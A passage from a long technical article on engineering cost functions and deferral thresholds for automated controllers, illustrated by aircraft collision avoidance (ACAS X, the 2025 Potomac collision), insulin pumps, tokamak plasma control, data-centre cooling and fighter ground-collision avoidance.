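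Designers can keep such a limit outside the reward function and check it separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly recommends that software that reads invoices and bank statements be held to a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as whether an amount is a debit or a credit. It proves that one program can have a higher weighted average score than another and still do worse on a critical item.

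Some of the other failures are easier to repair. Designers can fix the robot at the junctions by adding to the state a record of which side it chose first. Completeness is harder, because people may have no view about how much of one value to give up for another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can express a goal only if all the values involved can be compared. A hospital weighing a patient's dignity against their safety may have a lot of trouble meeting this requirement, while a bank counting dollars has little.

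### When to act at once and when to wait

Even a controller with a good reward function will sometimes choose wrongly, and it may be possible to wait for a person's judgment. If that judgment would be correct, the controller should act at once when

chance that the fixed payoffs pick the wrong action × loss if they do < cost of waiting

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that may leave a case undecided. If leaving a case undecided costs a fifth as much as an error, the program should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. Weather forecasters have long used a similar rule, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to checking answers before release. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of containing a fault, a check is worthwhile if it costs 20 percent of the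 loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40 percent.

When errors have unequal costs and a person can decide some cases, the controller needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives a middle range in which a person should decide, with decisions automated on either side. Suppose the first bank can pay an employee $3 to settle a case without error. It should approve payments with less than a 1.5 percent chance of fraud, refuse those above 75 percent and ask the employee about the rest. If asking costs more than about $11.30, the middle range disappears and the bank should return to its single threshold of 5.7 percent.

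Employees also make mistakes, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds the reviewer's error rate to the calculation. If a misread invoice costs $200, a check costs $3 and 5 percent of checked entries are still wrong, checking saves money only when the software's chance of error exceeds 6.5 percent. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be 1.5 percent.

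Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tried this kind of rule on predictions of whether the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed a cost of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction should then be reviewed when its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent, and a "warm" prediction when that chance is above 33.3 percent.

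Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error. It ranked the riskiest days slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did, but using it led to an average cost of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's simpler rule. The model had only 1,195 training examples from which to estimate risks near 1 percent. Full automation with a cost-based threshold had an average cost of 0.596, so adding a reviewer guided by the risk model reduced the cost only slightly.

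In these papers, the chance of error is the chance of a wrong prediction. But the payoffs may also be wrong, as they were for the family at the motel, and the fraud score doesn't measure that risk. The bank could estimate it by having experienced staff take plenty of time to decide a sample of past cases again. If they would overturn 5 in 1,000 decisions and each of those mistakes cost $100, acting at once would lose an average of $0.50 per decision, which is less than the $3 cost of asking. The sample will probably miss very rare situations, even costly ones.

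For an emergency brake, waiting can cost as much as the wrong action, so the test favours acting even on rough payoffs.

### A checklist for designers

A controller can rely on a fixed reward function when the following conditions hold:

- Somebody has worked out the payoffs for every state the controller can reach, including what its default action does there. Similar states can share a payoff if somebody has checked that it is about right for them on average.
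- The predictions are calibrated wherever a small change in probability would change the action. If errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, the predictions also include the spread.
- Conditions stay as the designers assumed. This applies to the costs, to how often each state occurs and to what the controller's actions do.
- The errors are small enough to bear, or somebody can reverse them. The bank can apologise and approve a refused payment an hour later, but nobody can undo a collision.

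## How a cost function is built and tuned: aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a device, currently the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), that warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close. TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to locate those aircraft. It can then give a traffic alert, a recorded voice saying "Traffic, traffic", so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger is greater, it can give a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

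Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory designed a successor, ACAS X, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They based it on a written cost function and published the numbers in one version of that function.

ACAS X has variants for airliners (Xa), special procedures (Xo), light aircraft (Xp), helicopters (Xr) and unmanned aircraft (Xu). In all of them a computer chooses the instruction. The pilots normally have to carry it out in a crewed aircraft, while a remote pilot or the aircraft's own controls do so in an unmanned one. The standard for Xa has existed since 2018, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), nobody had put Xa into service by January 2026.

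### From rules to costs

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It estimates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots have 30 seconds. If this time is below a threshold and the aircraft may be too close in altitude, TCAS issues an instruction.

Many special rules surround this calculation. Engineers simulated encounters, studied the ones that went badly, rewrote the rules and simulated again. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that by then engineers no longer knew why some of the rules were there, and that a correction in one place could cause unexpected changes elsewhere. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

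Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers should instead model how aircraft and pilots behave, put a cost on each bad outcome and let a computer derive the rules. They tried this on a simplified problem and compared the result with TCAS in simulation. In one of their example encounters, the computed rules prevented a near-collision that TCAS didn't, and in another the reverse happened. Passengers in some encounters would therefore be safer with the old system, although this doesn't refute the method.

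Kochenderfer and colleagues also foresaw a problem with certification. An engineer can read a rule and object to it, but may not be able to make sense of millions of computed numbers. The safety community would therefore have to trust the method that produced the numbers, as well as the usual simulations and flight tests.

### The state and the costs

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe a fuller version. Its state has five variables:

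- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own
- the vertical speed of one's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the time until a possible near-collision
- the instruction now in force, and how far the pilots have got in responding to it

A near-collision means the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To keep the calculation manageable, the designers allow each variable only a limited number of values, such as 31 for relative altitude and 25 for each vertical speed. Combining these values gives about 15 million states.

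The model of motion gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. Both aircraft may speed up or slow down vertically at random. In the model, pilots begin to follow a first instruction after five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity), and a changed instruction after three seconds, accelerating at a third of g.

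Asmar and Kochenderfer list seventeen costs. These are some of them:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 |
| Issuing an instruction | 0.0025 |
| Reversing it, for example from climb to descend | 0.008 |
| Strengthening it to a faster climb or descent | 0.009 |
| Weakening it | 0.001 |
| Ordering a manoeuvre when the aircraft are over 1,000 feet apart in altitude | 0.03 |
| Each time step with no instruction in force | −0.000000001 |

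One near-collision is therefore as bad as 400 instructions. If these were the only two costs, an instruction would be worth issuing whenever it lowered the chance of a near-collision by more than 1 in 400. The last entry is a tiny reward that favors ending an instruction once the danger has passed.

### Computing the table

The computer uses the first section's formula for repeated decisions, with a cost C(x, θ) in place of the reward, and works backwards from the end of an encounter. Let J_k(θ) be the lowest expected cost with k steps left. Starting with J_0 = 0 everywhere, the computer repeatedly calculates

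J_k(θ) = min over x of [C(x, θ) + Σ P(θ′ | θ, x) J_{k−1}(θ′)]

This technique is called dynamic programming. It accounts for the system's option to wait and choose again a second later. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an instruction now would leave a 0.0005 chance of a near-collision. Its expected cost is 0.0025 + 0.0005 = 0.003. If the system waits a second, there is an 80 percent chance that the other aircraft will level off and make any instruction unnecessary. Otherwise the system issues the instruction a second late, which leaves a 0.002 chance of a near-collision. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (0.0025 + 0.002) = 0.0009, so the system should wait.

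When the aircraft are closer, the same delay might leave a 0.05 chance of a near-collision. The cost of waiting is then 0.2 × 0.0525 = 0.0105, and the system should issue the instruction at once, without anyone having to write a rule for when to stop waiting. In simulations of two level aircraft approaching head-on, Asmar and Kochenderfer found that ACAS X gave its instruction about five seconds later than TCAS.

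### Using the table in flight

The aircraft carries the results as a lookup table of the expected cost of every permitted action at each point on a grid of states. Storing only the best action at each point would take less memory, but the real state usually lies between grid points. The computer can estimate the cost of climbing there by averaging the costs of climbing at neighbouring points, but it can't average "climb" and "descend".

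The exact state is also unknown. TCAS uses a single best estimate, while ACAS X uses a set of weighted possible states and averages the costs over them. Suppose half the weight is on states with the other aircraft 300 feet above and half on states with it 300 feet below. The average puts it at the same altitude, where it almost certainly isn't, so certainty equivalence fails here, as it did for the shop in the previous section.

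About once a second, the computer looks up the costs, adds others that depend on recent events, and selects the action with the lowest total. For example, reversing an instruction within ten seconds of issuing it adds 0.05, which makes the cost of an early reversal about 23 times that of issuing an instruction in the first place. The computer adds these costs in flight because including them in the table would require more state variables to record the history, and each new variable multiplies the table's size.

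Some of the added costs are infinite, which prohibits the actions they apply to. If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, they exchange messages so that they don't both climb. When they choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and an infinite cost forces the other to reverse. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that this is not optimal in general, because the table was computed as if no other aircraft would restrict an aircraft's later choices. They kept the scheme partly because TCAS had used it for years.

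Another infinite cost rules out every instruction once a descending aircraft passes below 900 feet. TCAS has the same limit, which mattered in the 2025 collision over Washington.

### Tuning by trial

The cost of 0.008 for a reversal came from tuning rather than from a study of how much harm reversals do. Asmar and Kochenderfer write only that they chose the costs after several rounds. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the process in more detail, covering nine rounds over fifteen months.

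In each round of tuning, analysts set the costs, computed a new table and tested it in simulation. They measured safety on millions of artificial encounters, generated by a model built from nine months of US radar data. To see how often the system would disturb normal flights, they used more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. Then they listed the behavior they disliked, worked out which costs were responsible and changed them.

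The original objective was to increase safety and reduce the number of instructions. The first three tables issued fewer instructions than TCAS, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend. Analysts considered these more disruptive than an instruction to level off, which often matches what the pilots already intend to do. They raised the general cost of an instruction and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the vertical speed the system asked for. Later tables replaced many of the climbs and descents with gentler instructions.

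Reversals were a bigger problem. The first table produced nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one encounter the system reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The analysts raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. They also specified that a reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first instruction and made it unsafe. They reasoned that a reversal in any other case meant the first instruction had been wrong.

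The changes to the reversal cost show how tuning can mix payoffs with predictions. Analysts disliked reversals partly because they predicted that pilots might be confused or reluctant to obey, but in the model, pilots responded to every changed instruction after three seconds. A more realistic model would have made repeated reversals look dangerous without any special penalty. The penalty stood in for this missing pilot behavior, so 0.008 does not reflect only how undesirable a reversal is in itself. If engineers later improve the pilot model, they will also have to reconsider the penalty, or they will count the same problem twice.

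By the ninth round, the results compared with TCAS were as follows:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of near-collision | 59 percent lower |
| Climb, descend and other corrective instructions | 28 percent fewer |
| Reversals | about two-thirds fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53 percent fewer |
| Strengthened instructions | 6 percent more |

Holland and colleagues give two figures for the reduction in the total number of instructions, 50 and 59 percent. The safety figure means that for every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system on board, 36 would happen with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X would itself have caused more than half of those 15.

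The analysts accepted the rise in strengthened instructions as a side effect, even though their rule was that ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. A system that starts with the gentlest safe instruction will sometimes have to follow it with a stronger one. TCAS often weakens its instructions instead. In the simulations, it weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

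The analysts tuned the system on the same recorded encounters they used to calculate its rate of instructions, so the final table may suit those encounters unusually well. The recordings also came from a programme for monitoring TCAS instructions, so they may contain few encounters in which only ACAS X would have issued an instruction. Later FAA studies cited by the NTSB found a similar reduction in alerts (65 percent) but a safety improvement of only 20 percent.

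The analysts' preferences also reflected where they worked. In the United States, about half of the TCAS instructions recorded around airports occurred when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically while their pilots kept watch. Holland and colleagues set out to reduce these instructions and cut them by 67 percent. Pilots elsewhere rarely use this procedure, so a European team starting from the same model might have spent those months on other problems.

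### A second table for parallel runways

Another 12 percent of the recorded instructions came from approaches to parallel runways. At some airports, two aircraft descend side by side towards runways that are close together. Both crews are flying as planned, and an instruction to climb would interrupt a safe landing, although in most airspace an aircraft that near would justify an instruction.

None of the five state variables indicates whether the aircraft are on parallel approaches. Raising the penalty for instructions everywhere would have delayed warnings in places where the same positions and speeds are dangerous, so the designers computed a separate table for parallel approaches, which became the Xo variant. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system applies the special table to that aircraft and the ordinary table to all others.

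Pilots tell this system which costs to use by selecting an aircraft, whereas a fraud program would have to detect the situation of the family at the motel for itself. This works only if the pilots select the right aircraft.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. They collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter.

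The jet carried TCAS, which gave a traffic alert 19 seconds before the impact. At that moment the captain was about 450 feet up, turning to line up with the runway. His airline trained its crews to look for the other aircraft after a traffic alert but not to manoeuvre on the alert alone. For nine seconds after the alert, the crew probably couldn't pick out the helicopter's lights from the city lights behind it. The NTSB concluded that they didn't see the helicopter until about one second before the collision.

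TCAS did not instruct the pilots to climb because it blocks all instructions below 900 feet during descent. The NTSB thinks they would probably have followed an instruction to climb, since their airline trained crews to follow TCAS promptly even if it contradicted air traffic control. Investigators interviewed pilots at the airline, and many did not know the height at which instructions stop.

With the original lower limits, TCAS reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground to take off and ordered arriving aircraft to avoid them. Engineers raised the limits to reduce these nuisance alerts, accepting less protection near the ground. That choice may have been right at the time. Newer transponders can broadcast whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to screen out many of these alerts. This weakened one of the main reasons for the higher limits, but nobody adjusted them.

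ACAS X inherited the judgment as an infinite cost on instructions below the height limit. In the 2013 version, a near-collision costs 1, so below the limit even a certain near-collision can't justify an instruction. The designers surely didn't think an instruction at 850 feet was worse than a crash. Prohibiting instructions is a reasonable shortcut if nearly all of them at that height would be false alarms, but it also blocks the rare one that is needed.

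A finite cost would allow exceptions. For example, with an extra cost of 0.1, an instruction near the ground would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a near-collision by more than about 10 percentage points. To choose that number, somebody would have to work out how bad it is to interrupt a landing at 400 feet. Instructions to descend would also need a higher cost than instructions to climb. TCAS and ACAS X both already block instructions to descend at greater heights than other instructions.

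Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment arrangements, running each at least 100 times with varying errors in the position readings. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and obeyed every instruction after a five-second delay.

| Change | Fall in near-collision risk, compared with the equipment and limits of that night |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | more than 65 percent |
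| ACAS Xa on the jet, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | more than 90 percent |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | more than 50 percent |

Installing ACAS Xa without changing the limit would have given the crew a traffic alert about eight seconds earlier, but still no instruction. The 90 percent figure therefore depends on the lower limit. It also applies to only one encounter, with pilots who follow the instructions. Deciding whether to lower the limit everywhere would also require knowing how many extra false alarms this would cause during ordinary landings, which the NTSB doesn't report.

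The NTSB listed the limitations of the collision warning equipment, including TCAS, as a contributing factor in the accident rather than the main cause. It attributed the probable cause first to the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Air traffic control also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that he had the jet in sight, but had probably identified the wrong aircraft. The NTSB also blamed the control tower's heavy workload and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, on a route with a ceiling of 200 feet.

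The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. In one of them, A-26-34, it asks the agency to study whether it can safely lower the limits for traffic alerts and instructions in ACAS Xa. In another, it asks the FAA to require the modified system on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, if the study finds the change safe. The NTSB also wants ACAS X on new and existing airliners regardless of the study's outcome, and ACAS Xr on helicopters near the busiest airports once the ACAS Xr standard is complete.

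The FAA restricted the airspace around the airport immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of the helicopter route near the runway from its charts and stopped the use of certain runways during some helicopter flights. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than its urgent recommendation that month. These changes make a similar encounter there much less likely, but they don't affect the 900-foot limit. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, a crew descending below that height at any airport could still expect a traffic alert but no instruction.

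## Where machines act on fixed costs without waiting for a person

In an airliner, the pilots carry out the instructions of a collision avoidance system. Many other controllers operate pumps, valves or control surfaces directly. Examples include the controllers of insulin pumps, fusion experiments and data centre cooling plants, and a system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground. In all four, engineers fixed the objective in advance, but the time available for each action ranges from a tenth of a millisecond to several minutes.

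### Automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leads to high glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much leads to low glucose, which can make patients lose consciousness within hours. An automated system, also called an artificial pancreas, combines a pump with a glucose sensor and a program that sets the dose, typically every five minutes.

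Many of these programs use model predictive control. The program predicts how glucose would change under various sequences of doses and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. It delivers only the first dose, then takes a new reading and plans again. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* gives a cost for each step. If g is the predicted glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a the dose and a′ the previous dose, the cost is

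α₁[70 − g]₊² + α₂[g − 180]₊² + α₃a² + α₄(a − a′)²

The brackets [ ]₊ turn any negative value into zero, so glucose between 70 and 180 adds no penalty. The last two terms discourage large doses and sudden changes. Designers make α₁ larger than α₂ because low glucose is the more urgent danger. If α₁ is 10 and α₂ is 1, a prediction of 60 adds a penalty of 1,000, the same as a prediction of about 212. Caution is also needed because the pump can add or withhold insulin but can't take back a dose.

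The paper calls these terms "algorithmic penalties rather than clinical guarantees". They make low glucose expensive, but they don't rule it out.

As with the shop's order, a forecast of the average is not enough. If glucose is equally likely to be 60 or 120 in an hour, the average is 90, which has a cost of zero, but the expected cost is 500. Some programs therefore also predict how uncertain future glucose is, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that don't need patients to announce their meals.

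Designers can also adapt the penalties to a group of patients. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* applies no penalty while glucose stays within a zone, whose limits can change over time. Outside the zone, the penalty for high glucose depends on how fast glucose is changing and how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. This penalty is larger when glucose stays high without rising steeply. Other terms penalise changes in glucose and put separate weights on raising and lowering insulin delivery.

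*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a randomised trial with 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each spent 12 days with an automated system and 12 days with a pump and sensor, with which they chose the doses themselves. They lived at home without remote monitoring. With the automated system, time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 69 percent, a gain of nearly two hours a day. Time below 70 fell from 3.5 to 1.6 percent, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. The engineers had made the algorithm less aggressive than their earlier version for safety, so a different choice of costs might have given a different balance between highs and lows.

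A similar trial, *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, randomised 29 adults whose diabetes was already well controlled. Their time in the same range rose from 65.6 to 76.2 percent. But results differ a lot between trials. In the meta-analysis *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, real differences between trials, rather than chance, accounted for 93 percent of the variation in time in range. That figure dropped to 32 percent for the 13 of 41 trials with a low risk of bias.

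Meals are difficult because insulin under the skin acts so slowly that a dose given once glucose is visibly rising is already late. Many systems therefore rely on patients to enter what they are about to eat. One program described in the *On the road* review instead fits a curve to recent sensor readings and estimates the probability that something has disturbed them. If that probability is high, the program gives an early dose, scaled to the probability and to the patient's usual daily insulin. That insulin stays in the body even if the patient hasn't eaten.

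Exercise can lower glucose, and a pump that carries only insulin can't raise it. It can only stop delivering insulin early. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes a program that uses a patient's typical eating and sleeping patterns and aims for glucose as low as is safe. Unplanned exercise, such as running for a train, doesn't fit those patterns. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* adds that people respond differently to insulin and that the same person's response changes over time.

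A faulty sensor can make the program miscalculate the dose even when every weight in its cost function is right. If glucose is really 80 but the sensor reports 220, the program will calculate that more insulin is needed, and tuning α₁ can't fix that. The system has to detect that the reading is implausible and stop using it, after which the pump normally returns to a preset rate.

That fallback is used often. In the trial with 36 adults, the automated system ran only 90.2 percent of the time. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes another trial, in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8 percent of their time in the target glucose range with fully automated delivery and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. One of them had a severe episode of low glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.

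### Magnetic control of fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses a magnetic field to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Researchers build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion as a source of energy. Coils around the ring shape the plasma and keep it off the walls. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so nobody can steer the plasma by hand.

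Traditional controllers first work out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correct it. Even fast programs take one or two milliseconds to reconstruct the shape each time, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). A neural network can skip this step and convert the raw measurements into commands for the coils.

In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained such a network for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with 19 control coils. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. All the training took place in a simulator. The reward depended on how closely the plasma's current, position and boundary matched targets the researchers had chosen, and the simulation ended with a penalty if the plasma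 or the coils went outside their limits.

Degrave and colleagues converted each measure into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores in a way that gave extra weight to the worst ones. A plain average would give 0.63 to a plasma that scored 0.9 for current, 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for position, even though a plasma drifting into the wall is of little use.

The finished network controlled the real machine without further training, sending commands 10,000 times a second. It held several plasma shapes and, in one experiment, two separate plasmas in the same vessel. The magnetic equations behind the simulator are well understood, and during training the researchers varied the quantities they were unsure of. They also added terms to the reward that steered the plasma away from conditions the simulator represented badly. These terms were unrelated to the quality of the plasma and only made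 up for weaknesses in the predictions, much like the extra penalty on reversals in aircraft collision avoidance.

The network doesn't output a forecast during a discharge (a single run of the machine). As with the bank program trained to copy its staff, engineers can't inspect its predictions and payoffs separately. Before the discharge, physicists decide which plasma is worth making. The reward doesn't include that judgment, and the controller only has to follow their targets.

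In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) worked on three of the network's weaknesses: limited accuracy, a steady-state error, and long training for each new task. A steady-state error is a gap between plasma and target that stays constant instead of closing. Traditional controllers can remove it by adding up past errors and correcting more strongly the longer the gap lasts. Tracey and colleagues changed the network's design and training, and experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements they had found in simulation. They presented this as progress towards routine accurate use, so the method was not yet routine in 2023.

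*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* applies the approach to high-performance discharges on DIII-D, an American tokamak, and sets up the training problem for controlling the plasma's shape and position. A reward for matching the plasma to its target carries over easily from one tokamak to another, but the simulator doesn't, because each machine has its own coils, sensors and power supplies. The experiments at Lausanne are therefore weak evidence of how well a network would control a different machine.

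### Cooling data centres and large buildings

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) reports that cooling accounts for 35 percent of a data centre's electricity use. Typical controllers hold temperature and humidity at set points without considering how much energy this uses.

A plant can often provide the same cooling in more than one way. A fan's power draw rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power. An automated controller looks for such savings across the whole plant. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes one that adjusts fan speeds and water flow. It makes small random changes within safe limits, learns a linear model of how temperatures respond, and then uses model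 predictive control, as the insulin programs do.

The cost function typically contains the price of energy and some protection against overheating. If that protection is a penalty of $5 for an hour at one degree above the limit, and preventing that hour takes $8 of electricity, the controller will let the room overheat. Designers who don't want this can set a firm temperature limit instead and minimise energy use within it.

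Published savings on data-centre cooling vary. In 2016 Google reported that following a neural network's recommendations had cut its cooling energy by 40 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised that claim in 2018 because nobody had peer-reviewed it and others couldn't reproduce it. The paper describes Lazic and colleagues' own result, a 17.9 percent cost reduction at Google's data centres with model predictive control, as rigorously documented. It also cites a 2025 report that a program that learned from stored operating data saved 14 to 21 percent of energy in a working data centre.

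Savings have been somewhat smaller in ordinary commercial buildings. DeepMind and Google, working with the building-equipment company Trane, tested reinforcement learning at two sites and saved about 9 percent of energy at one and 13 percent at the other, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The paper lists evaluation, learning from old data and keeping within constraints among the difficulties.

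Evaluating a new controller is difficult because nobody can run it and the old one on the same building at the same time. Suppose a building uses 100 megawatt-hours in one week under the old controller and 90 in the next, cooler week under the new one. If the old controller would have used 94 in the cooler week, the new one saved about 4 percent, not 10. The baseline also matters, since a badly adjusted plant is easy to improve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports reductions in the low double digits for early learned controllers, measured against manual settings. It also criticizes researchers for often publishing a forecast's accuracy without measuring how much energy it saved.

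A building gives people plenty of time to intervene compared with a plasma. In 2018, Google gave a program direct control of cooling in some of its data centres, and the program chose new settings every five minutes. Operators could leave the automatic mode at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. Those rules waste energy, but engineers had relied on them for years. Operators may need this option when equipment fails or something else happens that is missing from the data, because a program trained on normal operation has been trained on few emergencies.

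### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

On a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this incident in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce systems that monitor a pilot or another controller and step in when either is about to do something unsafe.

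Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path, with a safety margin, against a stored map of the terrain. If the two meet, the system starts the recovery. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of five times the force of gravity. Engineers could check this manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots liked it because it matched their training.

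#### Ranking the aims

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its aims instead of giving them weights:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction for people building open-source versions, explains that the system does nothing unless it's clear that acting would improve safety and that the danger is real. If a navigation sensor fails, the computer may miscalculate which way is up and pull the aircraft into the ground, so Auto GCAS switches itself off when a part it depends on has failed. It also doesn't intervene during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

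To decide when an automatic pull-up counts as interference, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic pull-up doesn't interfere if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground. An attentive pilot would already have reacted by then. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft fell more than 900 feet a second on average, and at that rate 1.5 seconds corresponds to more than 1,350 feet.

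If the system instead used weights, with a crash counted as 999 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the aircraft would pull up whenever the chance of a crash exceeded one in a thousand, like the car's emergency brake with the same weights. Pilots who train by flying fast through valleys would probably exceed that threshold all the time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. A false pull-up therefore does more harm than the interruption alone, because it may leave the pilot without protection on later flights.

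Designers could include this loss in the penalty for a false pull-up, but they would have to know how many pilots would switch the system off and for how long. They don't need to know this if they rank the aims instead, because the system then acts only when a crash is almost certain, and at that point any sensible weights would favour pulling up.

The system can wait that long because a fighter can climb so steeply. Slower aircraft can't, but they can turn tightly, so versions for them choose among a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to approve such a system for small civil aircraft in the United States. An experimental version made few nuisance pull-ups in 53 test flights, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its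 software.

Nobody can follow the ranking literally. LeClair and colleagues point out that every safety system has some chance of causing harm, so a system that put "do no harm" absolutely first could never act. An absolute ranking also violates the continuity axiom from the reward hypothesis, so no reward function can express it. For civil aircraft, LeClair and colleagues would instead accept a small risk that the system causes a crash and weigh it against the number of people who now die when aircraft fly into the ground. The designers do this weighing once, when they decide how much risk to accept, and the aircraft doesn't repeat it in flight.

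#### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since the US Air Force began using it in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers, as minimums, when she announced in December 2026 that Israel would install the system in its F-16s. Because Lockheed Martin's page is undated, she may have been repeating an older count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* still lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

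The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The 98 percent figure describes the system's capability. Confirming it would require counting not only saves but also the crashes the system failed to prevent, including those where a pilot had turned it off. The FAA VAIL Project reports no such crashes among F-16s in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. Auto GCAS is also spreading to other aircraft, including the F-35 and, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers.

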